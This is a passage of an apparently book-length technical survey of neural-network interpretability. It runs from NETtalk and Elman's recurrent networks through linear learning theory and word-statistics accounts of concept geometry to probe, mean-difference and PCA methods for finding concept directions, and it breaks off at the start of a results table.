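The split between vowels and consonants may come partly from how NETtalk's outputs were coded. Its 26 output units include some for vowel height, and they mark stress only on vowels, so the training targets already distinguished vowels from other sounds. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) removed this distinction by training a new network with one output unit for each sound. The network, again with 80 hidden units, got 90 per cent of the sounds right in 1,000 unseen words. Rosenberg averaged its hidden-unit activations for each of 48 sounds, and vowels still separated from consonants, with two exceptions.

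The finer branches differed from those in the first study, where the vowels had grouped by letter. The vowels now split by whether they are made at the front or back of the mouth, and then by the height of the tongue, while the consonants grouped by their usual letters. Rosenberg had changed the output code, the measure of similarity and the items he averaged, and any of these changes could have caused the difference. The top split stayed the same despite all three changes, so it deserves more confidence than the branches below it.

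Rosenberg also analysed ten vowels with *factor analysis*, a relative of PCA that rotates the main components to make them easier to interpret. Three factors explained 68 per cent of the variance. One weighted sum of these factors predicted the textbook values for each vowel's place in the mouth with a correlation of 0.96, and another weighted sum predicted tongue height equally well. The network seemed to represent where vowels are formed in the mouth, although nothing in its training referred to the mouth.

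Rosenberg then ran the same analysis on dictionary counts of how often each vowel sound is spelled with each letter. The correlation with place of articulation was 0.95, almost as high as before. Vowels made in similar places tend to share letters, as the vowels of "beat" and "bit" share "e" and "i". So "place of articulation" describes the network's states accurately, but much of the pattern could come from spelling. Any label that fits a set of states has this problem if something else in the data varies along with it.

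Tongue height is better evidence that the network learned something beyond the spelling counts. The counts predicted it with a correlation of only 0.79, which was not statistically significant. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height requires information about several letters at once, which the network has and the counts leave out.

He also found that the network mostly confused vowels with other vowels, especially ones close together on the map. The correlations with place and height were 0.87 and 0.85, but they are based on only ten vowels and four fitted weights, and both narrowly missed significance.

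In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski studied a smaller network that distinguished the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. They used 208 echoes, each described by its energy in 60 frequency bands. The best networks classified about 90 per cent of new echoes correctly, compared with 82.7 per cent for a method that copies the label of the most similar known echo. Gorman and Sejnowski related the hidden units' weights to features of the echoes, such as the width of their frequency range. They had to find the concepts as well as the units, because sonar has no everyday vocabulary like "vowel" and "consonant".

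### Word classes from word order

NETtalk processes each window of letters independently. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used recurrent networks, whose hidden state also depends on earlier inputs. His network received a stream of words and predicted the next one. It had 31 input units, 31 output units and 150 hidden units, plus 150 *context units* that held a copy of the previous hidden state.

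A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", by filling templates like "human, verb of eating, food" from a list of 29 words. The network received the resulting 27,534 words as one unbroken stream, six times. Each word had its own input unit, so no two inputs resembled each other, and the network had to learn any similarity between words from word order.

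The network could not predict the next word exactly, because many words can follow a word like "woman". Elman therefore compared its outputs with the actual probabilities of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, so the network had learned these probabilities well.

He then froze the weights, averaged the hidden states for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages into a tree. The tree split into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included groups of breakable and edible things.

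These are largely the classes that the program used to build the sentences, so Elman could check the tree against a known answer. But the labels include information that the network could not have learned. In the training data, the "large animals" can all eat people and smash plates, but nothing indicates their size. Elman acknowledged that the network has no access to what the categories mean, and Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

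### Does averaging create the classes?

In a footnote, Elman reported Tony Plate's warning about averaging each word's hidden states. A hidden state reflects the previous words as well as the current one. Words of the same class follow similar words, so their average hidden states will be similar even in a network that has learned nothing.

If we ignore the nonlinear function, the average state for a word is the sum of a part from the word itself and a part from its average context. Suppose the word parts are all a distance of 1 apart. "Man" and "woman" follow the same words, so their context parts are equal and their averages are also 1 apart. "Man" and "chase" follow different words, and if their context parts differ by 0.1, perpendicular to the difference between their word parts, their averages are $\sqrt{1 + 0.01}$, or about 1.005, apart. This difference of half a per cent is enough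 for the clustering to join all the nouns together before it joins any noun to a verb.

In response, Elman clustered all the individual states without averaging them. The upper part of the tree was the same, and no occurrence of a word fell on another word's branch. This rules out averaging as the source of the clusters, but they could still come from context, because each individual state also carries traces of the previous words. Elman does not report the obvious control, which would be to run the same sentences through an untrained network and cluster its states.

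In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", which had its own input unit, and ran the sentences through the frozen network. "Zog" appeared where "man" had been in the tree. Elman took this to mean that in certain contexts the network predicts "man" or something very like it. The input unit for "zog" had never been on during training, so its weights were still random, and only the context could have put "zog" among the human nouns. The result shows that the network uses context, but it also makes Plate's worry more serious.

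The individual states contain finer structure. The states for "boy" mostly form two groups, one for the start of a sentence and one for the end, and so do the states for "girl". Elman concluded that different occurrences of John are related to each other in the space in the same way as different occurrences of Mary. In vector terms, moving from the start of a sentence to the end would add roughly the same vector to both words. A tree cannot confirm this, because it shows which points are close but not the directions between them.

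### Sentences as paths

In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network of Elman's type on strings from a small artificial grammar. Cluster analysis showed that the network's hidden states carried information about the whole path taken through the grammar. Another limitation of cluster trees, however, is that they do not show how the network moves from one state to the next over time. Elman recognised this problem in 1990 and proposed plotting the states along their principal components.

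In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "boys", not the nearer "Mary". Some verbs required an object, some allowed one and some ruled one out. His network had 26 input and 26 output units, a main hidden layer of 70 units with 70 context units, and a narrow layer of ten units on each side of the main hidden layer.

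If $h_t$ is the hidden state after word $t$, $\bar h$ is the average state and $v_k$ is the $k$th principal component, then the position along that component is

$$z_k(t) = v_k \cdot (h_t - \bar h).$$

Plotting $z_k$ word by word turns a sentence into a path.

Sentences with singular and plural subjects followed different paths along the second component until the verb that had to agree with the subject. The first and third components distinguished verbs by whether they allowed or required an object. On the first and eleventh components, a relative clause traced a path similar in shape to that of a main clause, but in a different part of the space.

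These plots were the first to show clearly how a network's state moves in terms of concepts. The 1990 tree could show that "boy" and "boys" have different states, and the 1991 plots show that this difference persists through the words between the noun and its verb. The network has to retain the difference to get the verb right.

Elman's plots show how the network's hidden state changed during particular sentences. They are still some way from a rule for conceptual-level dynamics, which would use the current amounts of "plural subject" and "object expected", along with the next word, to predict the new amounts. Components that weren't plotted could also affect the next step, as the untracked amount of B did in the two-unit network.

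A layer of 70 units has 70 components, which make 2,415 possible pairs to plot, and an analyst who looks through enough of them may find a suggestive shape by chance. But an analyst who kept only the first two or three components, as is usual, would have missed the embedded clauses, which appeared on the eleventh.

### What the output uses

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria tested clustering and PCA on a network whose behaviour was fully known. The network, a version of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, including irregular ones such as "give" and "pint".

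The tree of average states mostly separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but it was misleading for individual words. "Give" appeared with "gibe", which has a long vowel, and "pint" appeared with "tint", which has a short one. Anyone who relied on the tree would have concluded that the network had learned the rules but missed the exceptions, when it got every exception right.

PCA misplaced many of the same words. The first three components accounted for 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot left out about three quarters of it. When Bullinaria reduced the hidden layer to 30 units, the first three components together still accounted for only about 38 per cent.

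A correct network can produce a misleading tree because the tree groups states by distance, while each output unit responds only to how far a state extends along the direction of its weights. The distance between "give" and "gibe" combines their differences in all 300 dimensions. Their similar spelling makes most of those differences small, but a small difference along an output unit's weights is enough to change the vowel.

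In 1989, Dennis Sanger proposed a way to include the outputs in the analysis. His *contribution analysis* multiplies the activation $h_i$ of each hidden unit $i$ by its weight $w_{oi}$ to output unit $o$, which gives the contribution $c_{oi} = w_{oi}h_i$. The contributions to one output add up to its weighted sum, apart from a constant. The method then applies PCA to the contributions instead of the activations.

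Suppose two hidden units vary independently, each spending half its time at either of two values:

| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Variance of activation | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Weight to the output | 0.1 | 5 |
| Contributions | 0 and 0.1 | 2 and 3 |
| Variance of contribution | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

PCA on the activations attributes 96 per cent of the variance to the first unit. PCA on the contributions attributes 99 per cent to the second unit, and only this result reflects what reaches the output.

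Bullinaria took this further by plotting states along the output weights themselves, which he thought gave a clearer picture. A state's inner product with an output unit's weights is the sum of the hidden units' contributions to that output. This sum shows whether the output unit comes on for "give", but unlike contribution analysis, it doesn't show which hidden units are responsible.

Both methods stop at the output's weighted sum, before the nonlinear function. With the S-shaped function that NETtalk uses, raising the sum from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.73, but raising it from 6 to 7 changes the output only from 0.998 to 0.999. The effect of the same contribution can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on the rest of the sum. In a deeper network, the weights into the next layer also don't show what later layers do with the result.

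### Single units that carry meaning

As researchers moved from studying single units to studying patterns across units, many came to assume that single units in a trained network would be uninterpretable. Elman wrote that a unit's activation may mean nothing in isolation. In 1995, Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues found a network with single units that could be interpreted. The network judged simple logical arguments from a problem set that also appears in the textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002).

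Berkeley and colleagues made a plot for each hidden unit, with one dot for every argument in the set. A dot's horizontal position showed the unit's activation for that argument, and its vertical position was random so that the dots would not hide one another. For many units, the dots formed separate vertical bands, and the arguments in a band shared identifiable features. A unit could thus carry several meanings, one for each band.

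The hidden units in this network had an unusual bell-shaped activation function, which peaks when the weighted sum is near a particular number and falls off on both sides. A small example shows how bands can arise. Suppose a unit has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights of 1, 1 and 0. The eight possible inputs produce only three weighted sums, 0, 1 and 2, which count how many of the first two inputs are on. If the bell peaks at 1, the activation is highest when exactly one of them is on, and the other two cases share a lower activation. With weights of 1, 1.3 and 0.4, the same inputs would produce eight different sums, and the activations would no longer fall into bands.

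Banding therefore depends on discrete inputs and on weights that happen to line up, so the finding may not carry over to networks with other activation functions or continuous inputs. The finding also doesn't contradict Smolensky, who said only that units need not match familiar concepts. Clustering or PCA on this network's states could have hidden the bands, because both methods combine the units. Plotting each unit's activations first takes little work, and in a network like this one it can make a change of basis unnecessary.

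## Why would training arrange concepts along linear axes?

Hinton's family-tree network and Elman's word predictor both learned hidden states sorted by distinctions that nobody had labelled in the training data. Those experiments show that training can do this, but not why. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) gives an exact explanation for one simplified kind of network. It removes the nonlinear function from a network with a hidden layer and solves the equations for how the weights change during training.

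A two-layer linear network computes $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its learning is still nonlinear, because the change in each weight matrix depends on the current values of the other.

### Four living things

In their main example, each of four items has its own input unit, and the network has to output the item's properties. (Rogers and McClelland had earlier trained a nonlinear network on a larger set of animals and plants.) The *Supplementary Information* by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gives the full table, up to a constant factor:

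| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SVD splits this table into *modes*, each pairing a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties. The item patterns can be found by counting the properties that each pair of items shares. The canary shares three with itself, two with the salmon and one with each plant. These counts form a matrix whose eigenvectors are the item patterns and whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Multiplying the canary's row by the pattern $(1,1,-1,-1)$ gives $3+2-1-1=3$, so the eigenvalue is 3 and the singular value is $\sqrt3$.

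| Mode | Pattern over the items | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 1, 1, 1, 1 | √7, about 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | 1, 1, −1, −1 | √3, about 1.73 |
| Canary or salmon | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1 |

Adding the modes one at a time builds up each item's properties. The first mode gives every item the four items' average for each property, which is 1 for "grows", 0.5 for "moves" and "has roots", and 0.25 for everything else. For the canary, the second mode raises "moves" to 1 and "flies" and "swims" to 0.5, and lowers "has roots" to 0. The third mode raises "flies" to 1 and lowers "swims" to 0.

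The last two singular values are equal, so SVD does not determine those two modes separately. The patterns $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$ would be equally valid, even though one of them groups canaries with oaks, which do not form a familiar category.

### How a mode grows

In the solution, the network's overall map has these same modes throughout training, and only their strengths change. If $a$ is the current strength of a mode and $s$ is its singular value, then

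$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ is a time unit that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The factor $s-a$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ appears because a signal has to pass through both layers, so a change in one layer has little effect while the other is still weak. Growth is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the error runs out. A mode reaches half its final strength at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/a_0-1)$, which is earlier for larger $s$.

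Training proceeds as follows for the table's singular values, with $\tau=1$ and $a_0=0.0001$. The middle columns show how much of its final strength each mode has reached.

| Time | Living thing | Animal or plant | Single items | Output for "salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 6% | 1% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 100% | 65% | 4% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 23% | 0.38 |
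| 5 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0.03 |

The last column shows a side effect. No example shows a flying salmon, but around time 3.4 the network gives nearly even odds that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals but not yet how to tell them from canaries. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones. The total error over all items and properties never rises, even while the network is making this mistake.

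Without a hidden layer, every mode grows from zero as $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, so all the modes reach half strength at the same time. The output for "salmon flies" stays at zero throughout training.

The same solution also gives the hidden states. Item $i$ sits at $\sqrt{a}\,v_i$ along the axis for a mode, where $v_i$ is the item's entry in the mode's pattern after the pattern is scaled to length one. At the end of training, the two animals are at +0.66 on the animal–plant axis and the two plants are at −0.66. The canary and the salmon have the same hidden state until the third mode grows.

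The theory explains which axes appear, how strong they are and in what order they form. It determines the axes only up to a rotation of the hidden layer, so they need not line up with single units. It therefore doesn't explain why some units in Hinton's network stood for nationality or generation. Nor is it evidence that networks prefer linear representations, because a network without a nonlinear function can't have any other kind.

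### When the assumptions fail

The solution requires a low learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and small starting weights that are roughly balanced between the layers.

If the starting weights are large, the network can learn the same map with different hidden states. For example, the first layer could double every state's position on the animal–plant axis and the second layer could halve it again, which would change the distances between hidden states without changing the outputs. In the preprint of the same article, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) compared pairs of networks trained on the same task. Two that started from small weights had different units but nearly identical similarities between items, much like the versions of NETtalk that gave matching trees. Two that started from large weights had different similarities as well. Distances between hidden states are therefore a good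 guide to the structure of the data only if training started from suitable weights, such as small ones.

Correlations between inputs change the order in which a network learns distinctions, so one that matters a great deal for the output can still be learned late if it varies little across the inputs. In one example, the network receives the two side lengths of a rectangle and has to report their difference. If the lengths are strongly correlated, most rectangles are nearly square and the difference varies little. According to the *Supplementary Information*, the learning time grows as $(1-\rho)^{-3/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, learning takes about 32 times as long as with uncorrelated sides.

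The progression from broad to fine also depends on the data and the training objective. It happens in the four-item example because the canary has more in common with the salmon than with the plants. If the canary had less in common with the salmon than with the plants, the canary–salmon mode would have a larger singular value than the animal–plant mode and come first. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reweights the errors in a simplified model of next-word prediction trained on squared error, and all the modes then grow at the same time.

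Some categories never get an axis at all. Saxe and colleagues hid a category in random data and calculated when the network would find it. Suppose each of the category's properties occurs with probability $p$ in its members, and every other pairing of an item and a property has probability $q$. The network finds the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1,$$

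where $K_o$ and $K_f$ are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and $N_o$ and $N_f$ are the totals. They write that a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties "can be easily learned" when the first fraction is 1, for example with $p=0.4$ and $q=0.1$. That seems generous. The left side is then 1.26, and their own formula gives a cosine of only 0.48 between the learned item pattern and the true one. The network has an axis for the category, but it is about 60 degrees off.

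### From linear networks to nonlinear ones

Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory produces a very similar progression. An earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), also found that linear networks plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly, as nonlinear networks do in simulations. These similarities in how learning progresses don't show that the same equation governs both kinds of network.

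Larger nonlinear networks also end up with structured states. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* (Huebner and Willits, 2018) describes recurrent networks that appeared to learn abstract, structured knowledge from five million words of speech to children under four. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that image networks organise objects in a hierarchy much like that of WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird". Like Elman's trees, these results don't establish that the distinctions lie along straight axes or formed one mode at a time.

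The linear theory doesn't cover some simple rules that nonlinear networks can learn. Suppose a network has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and should output +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Across the four possible cases, the output has zero correlation with either input, so the correlation table is all zeros. It therefore has no modes, and a linear network learns nothing. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer can learn the rule. The four-item example avoids this problem by giving each item its own input unit, so a linear map can learn any table of properties. This isn't guaranteed for real inputs such as pixels.

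Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures very little of human semantic knowledge and can't perform context-dependent computation, among other limits. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to address some of these limits by using linear modules to build a theory of ReLU networks, whose units output zero instead of negative values. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) presents direct counter-evidence to linear representation. It lists several trained networks that represent something in a nonlinear form, including a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers.

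### The pull of next-word prediction

Language models have nonlinear layers, but their last step is nearly linear. The model takes the final state $f(x)$ for a context $x$ and computes its inner product with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next word $y$. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. In the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

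$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big).$$

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for linear structure. They assumed that each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", and that each combination is a different word.

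The first reason concerns contexts that leave a concept such as gender open. If the odds of "king" over "queen" equal the odds of "man" over "woman" in every such context, then $f(x)$ has the same inner product with both difference vectors. The two vectors must then have the same component in every direction that those contexts span. The odds are equal if the concepts are statistically independent, but concepts in text rarely are. For example, a sentence about a medieval battle makes "king" more likely than "queen" without ruling out either, and it needn't shift the odds of "man" over "woman" by the same amount.

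The second reason applies when the context does settle the concept, so that some words should have zero probability. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors in whatever direction separates the contexts. Suppose that direction is $(1,0)$, and the difference vectors for two word pairs start in opposite directions, at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Training increases only the first coordinate. By the time the vectors are $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$, their cosine is 0.92, and at $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ it is 0.98. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine tends to 1 in a simplified part of the training problem. But the convergence is slow. In this example, with contexts at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, getting from 0 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as getting from 0 to 5, because the updates shrink as the error does.

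In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. The researchers also used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to compare French and Spanish versions of the same passages. The average difference between the model's final states for the two versions aligned better with the difference vectors for related words than with those for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

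Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs apply only to the last layer, just before the word scores. The proofs treat $f(x)$ as a vector that training can move freely, so they don't cover how the earlier layers produce it. They therefore don't justify looking for directions in the middle of a network.

### Geometry from word counts

More recent work starts from the statistics of text. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. Define

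$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. The matrix $M$ has an entry for each pair of words, which is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often. To a good approximation, a word's coordinate on each axis is its entry in an eigenvector of $M$, times the square root of the eigenvalue. The hidden states in Saxe and colleagues' theory have the same form, but they come from the property table instead of word counts.

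The arrangement of the vectors thus depends on the pattern in $M$. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada et al., 2025) assumes that words have yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. Changing one attribute then multiplies a word's chance of appearing near any given word by a factor that doesn't depend on its other attributes. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a fixed difference, so the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

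For hierarchies, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) assumes that $M$ depends only on the number of links $d$ between two words in WordNet, and that it falls as $d$ grows. The fitted curve is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. For the seven words "organism", "animal", "plant", "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", this curve gives leading eigenvalues of about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first eigenvector has the same sign for every word, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The four-item example had the same order, but in time rather than in eigenvalue size.

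Nava and Wyart found the predicted axes in word2vec vectors for many sampled 15-word trees and in the output word vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. The agreement was far better than for shuffled words. Their proof covers only word2vec-style vectors. The Gemma test covers the vectors $g(y)$, which are the same in every sentence, and leaves out words with more than one meaning among the candidates.

The same calculation doesn't always produce one axis per concept. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table with this pattern are waves, and the two slowest waves place the months on a circle. The word vectors for years follow the predicted smooth curve except for kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's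 heavy coverage breaks the assumption that no year is special.

They also tested whether the circle depends on how often the months appear near each other. They erased all co-occurrence information between months from a table of 25,000 words, and the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski", which appear near some months more than others, carry enough information to reconstruct the circle. An axis or a circle can therefore reflect the statistics of a large part of the vocabulary, which makes it hard to remove by editing a few sentences.

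Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word vectors too, but they also compared them with residual-stream states in Gemma 2 2B and found similar shapes. "May" is out of place among the word vectors for months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer. The network is using the sentence to correct the position of "May", and the theory, which relies on word counts, doesn't explain how.

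## How is the direction for a concept found?

The theories in the previous section derive directions from the statistics of the training data. That calculation isn't practical for a concept such as truthfulness in a large language model, so researchers estimate the direction from examples. They run the network on texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, record the state at one layer and one token of each text, and compare the two sets of states. The three common methods of comparison can give very different directions from the same data.

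### Averages, probes and principal components

The simplest procedure subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-,$$

where $\bar h_+$ is the average state for texts with the concept and $\bar h_-$ is the average for texts without it. As *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes, the examples needn't come in pairs. The procedure does assume that the two sets differ on average only in the concept. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, $d$ contains length as well as truth.

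When the examples come in pairs, $d$ is also the average of the paired differences. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that adding $d$ to every state without the concept brings those states closer to their partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This follows from a general property of averages, and it doesn't show what the network does with the states.

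A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on the states. In its usual form, it gives the probability that a state $h$ has the concept as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is $w$. A probe needs labelled examples but no pairs, and it assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two classes. A version trained by regression can also handle a graded property, such as a date, whereas the other two procedures need a yes-or-no concept.

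In one idealised case there is a formula for the best probe. Suppose the states of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and both clouds have the same *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$, which records how much the states vary along each axis and how far the axes vary together. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain that the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}d$$

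then separates the classes better than any other.

Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data, because for 4,000 units it has about eight million distinct entries. With fewer examples than units, the estimate has no inverse, and a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training examples perfectly, even a random one. Only its accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on is therefore informative. Sadeghi and Becker make the estimate invertible by adding a number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry. As $\lambda$ grows, the resulting direction turns towards $d$.

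The third procedure applies PCA to paired differences. Each pair might be the same question with a true and a false answer, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two states of pair $i$. For any direction $v$ of length one, the average squared extent of the differences along $v$ has two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (d_i\cdot v)^2 = (\text{variance of the } d_i \text{ along } v) + (d\cdot v)^2.$$

The last term comes from the shift that all pairs share, which the analyst wants to find. Standard PCA subtracts the average first, which removes this term. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the procedure in this centred form. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* instead gives each difference a random sign, so that the differences average roughly zero and PCA keeps the shared shift. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, offers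 a version that also keeps the shared shift, by measuring both states of a pair from their midpoint.

If every pair differs by the same vector, the random-sign version finds that vector, but the centred version finds nothing because subtracting the mean leaves no variance. This case counts only against the centred version, although Im and Li use it to argue against PCA of differences. No version of PCA determines the sign of the direction, so the analyst has to check which set of states lies further along it.

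### Four directions from the same two classes

Suppose the states without a concept average $(0,0)$ and those with it average $(2,0)$. Within each class, the variance is 1 along each axis and the covariance is 0.8, so states that lie far to the right also tend to lie high up. The difference of averages is $d = (2,0)$, which points along the horizontal axis. For the best probe,

$$\Sigma^{-1}d = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

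which is about 39 degrees away from $d$.

For PCA, suppose each pair consists of one random state from each class. The differences between paired states then have a variance of 2 along each axis and a covariance of 1.6. Centred PCA gives $(1,1)$, the direction in which the noise is greatest. If each difference is given a random sign, the shared shift adds $2^2 = 4$ to the horizontal variance, and PCA gives about $(1, 0.35)$. The last column of the table shows how many states each direction classifies correctly, assuming that the classes are bell-shaped and equal in size and that the threshold is midway between their averages.

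| Procedure | Direction | Angle from $d$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Best linear probe | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95% |
| PCA of differences, random signs | (1, 0.35) | 19° | 78% |
| PCA of differences, centred | (1, 1) | 45° | 70% |

The probe puts weight on the vertical axis, even though both classes average zero there, because the vertical coordinate helps estimate how much of the horizontal coordinate is noise. For example, the horizontal coordinate of the state $(1.3, 1.5)$ is closer to 2 than to 0, which suggests that the concept is present. But states with a vertical coordinate of 1.5 have, on average, $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ of horizontal noise. Subtracting this leaves 0.1, so the concept is probably absent.

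If the two texts in each pair were identical apart from the concept, and their states therefore had the same noise, the noise would cancel and every difference would be $(2,0)$. PCA with random signs would then give the same direction as the difference of averages. The best probe for single states would still be $(1,-0.8)$, because no subtraction removes the noise from a single state.

### Reading a concept and changing it

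In this example the concept moves the average state by $(2,0)$, which raises the probe's score, $w\cdot h$ with $w=(1,-0.8)$, by 2. The shift $(1.22,-0.98)$, which points along the probe direction, raises the score by the same amount with a shorter step. But it moves the state only 61 per cent as far along the horizontal axis, and it also moves it down, which the concept doesn't do. If later layers respond to the horizontal axis, this shift will produce less than the concept's usual effect.

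An analyst who has only the probe can recover the other direction by multiplying the probe's weight vector $w$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Here $\Sigma w = (0.36, 0)$, which points along $d$. Neuroscientists make a similar conversion when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder often gives weight to places with no relevant signal to cancel noise they share with other places.

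Reading and writing directions can differ even without noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a state that combines some amount of "cat" along one vector with some amount of "happy" along another. To read "cat" exactly, a probe has to be perpendicular to the vector for "happy", and it doesn't have to point along the vector for "cat". This is also why coordinates and projections differed in Jordan's example, with basis vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$. The coordinate for $(1,-1)$ is a state's inner product with $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, which is perpendicular to $(\tfrac12,1)$ and about 18 degrees away from $(1,-1)$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats a displacement and a readout as different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of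 numbers of the same length.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. They tested $d$ itself and the directions computed with 13 values of $\lambda$. For each direction, they measured how well it separated unseen examples and how much the model's output changed when they added it to the state, which is called *steering*. For a fair comparison, they scaled the added directions so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

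The best probes scored a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for $d$. Steering worked best with directions closer to $d$. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as $d$ did. For sentiment, it worked about as well as $d$, and a direction between the two worked better than either, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Across ten layers of each model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to $d$ as the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

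*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the procedures on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Detection scores mean the same as the percentages above, so 0.5 is chance. A language model graded the steered text from 0 to 2.

| Procedure | Detection | Steering |
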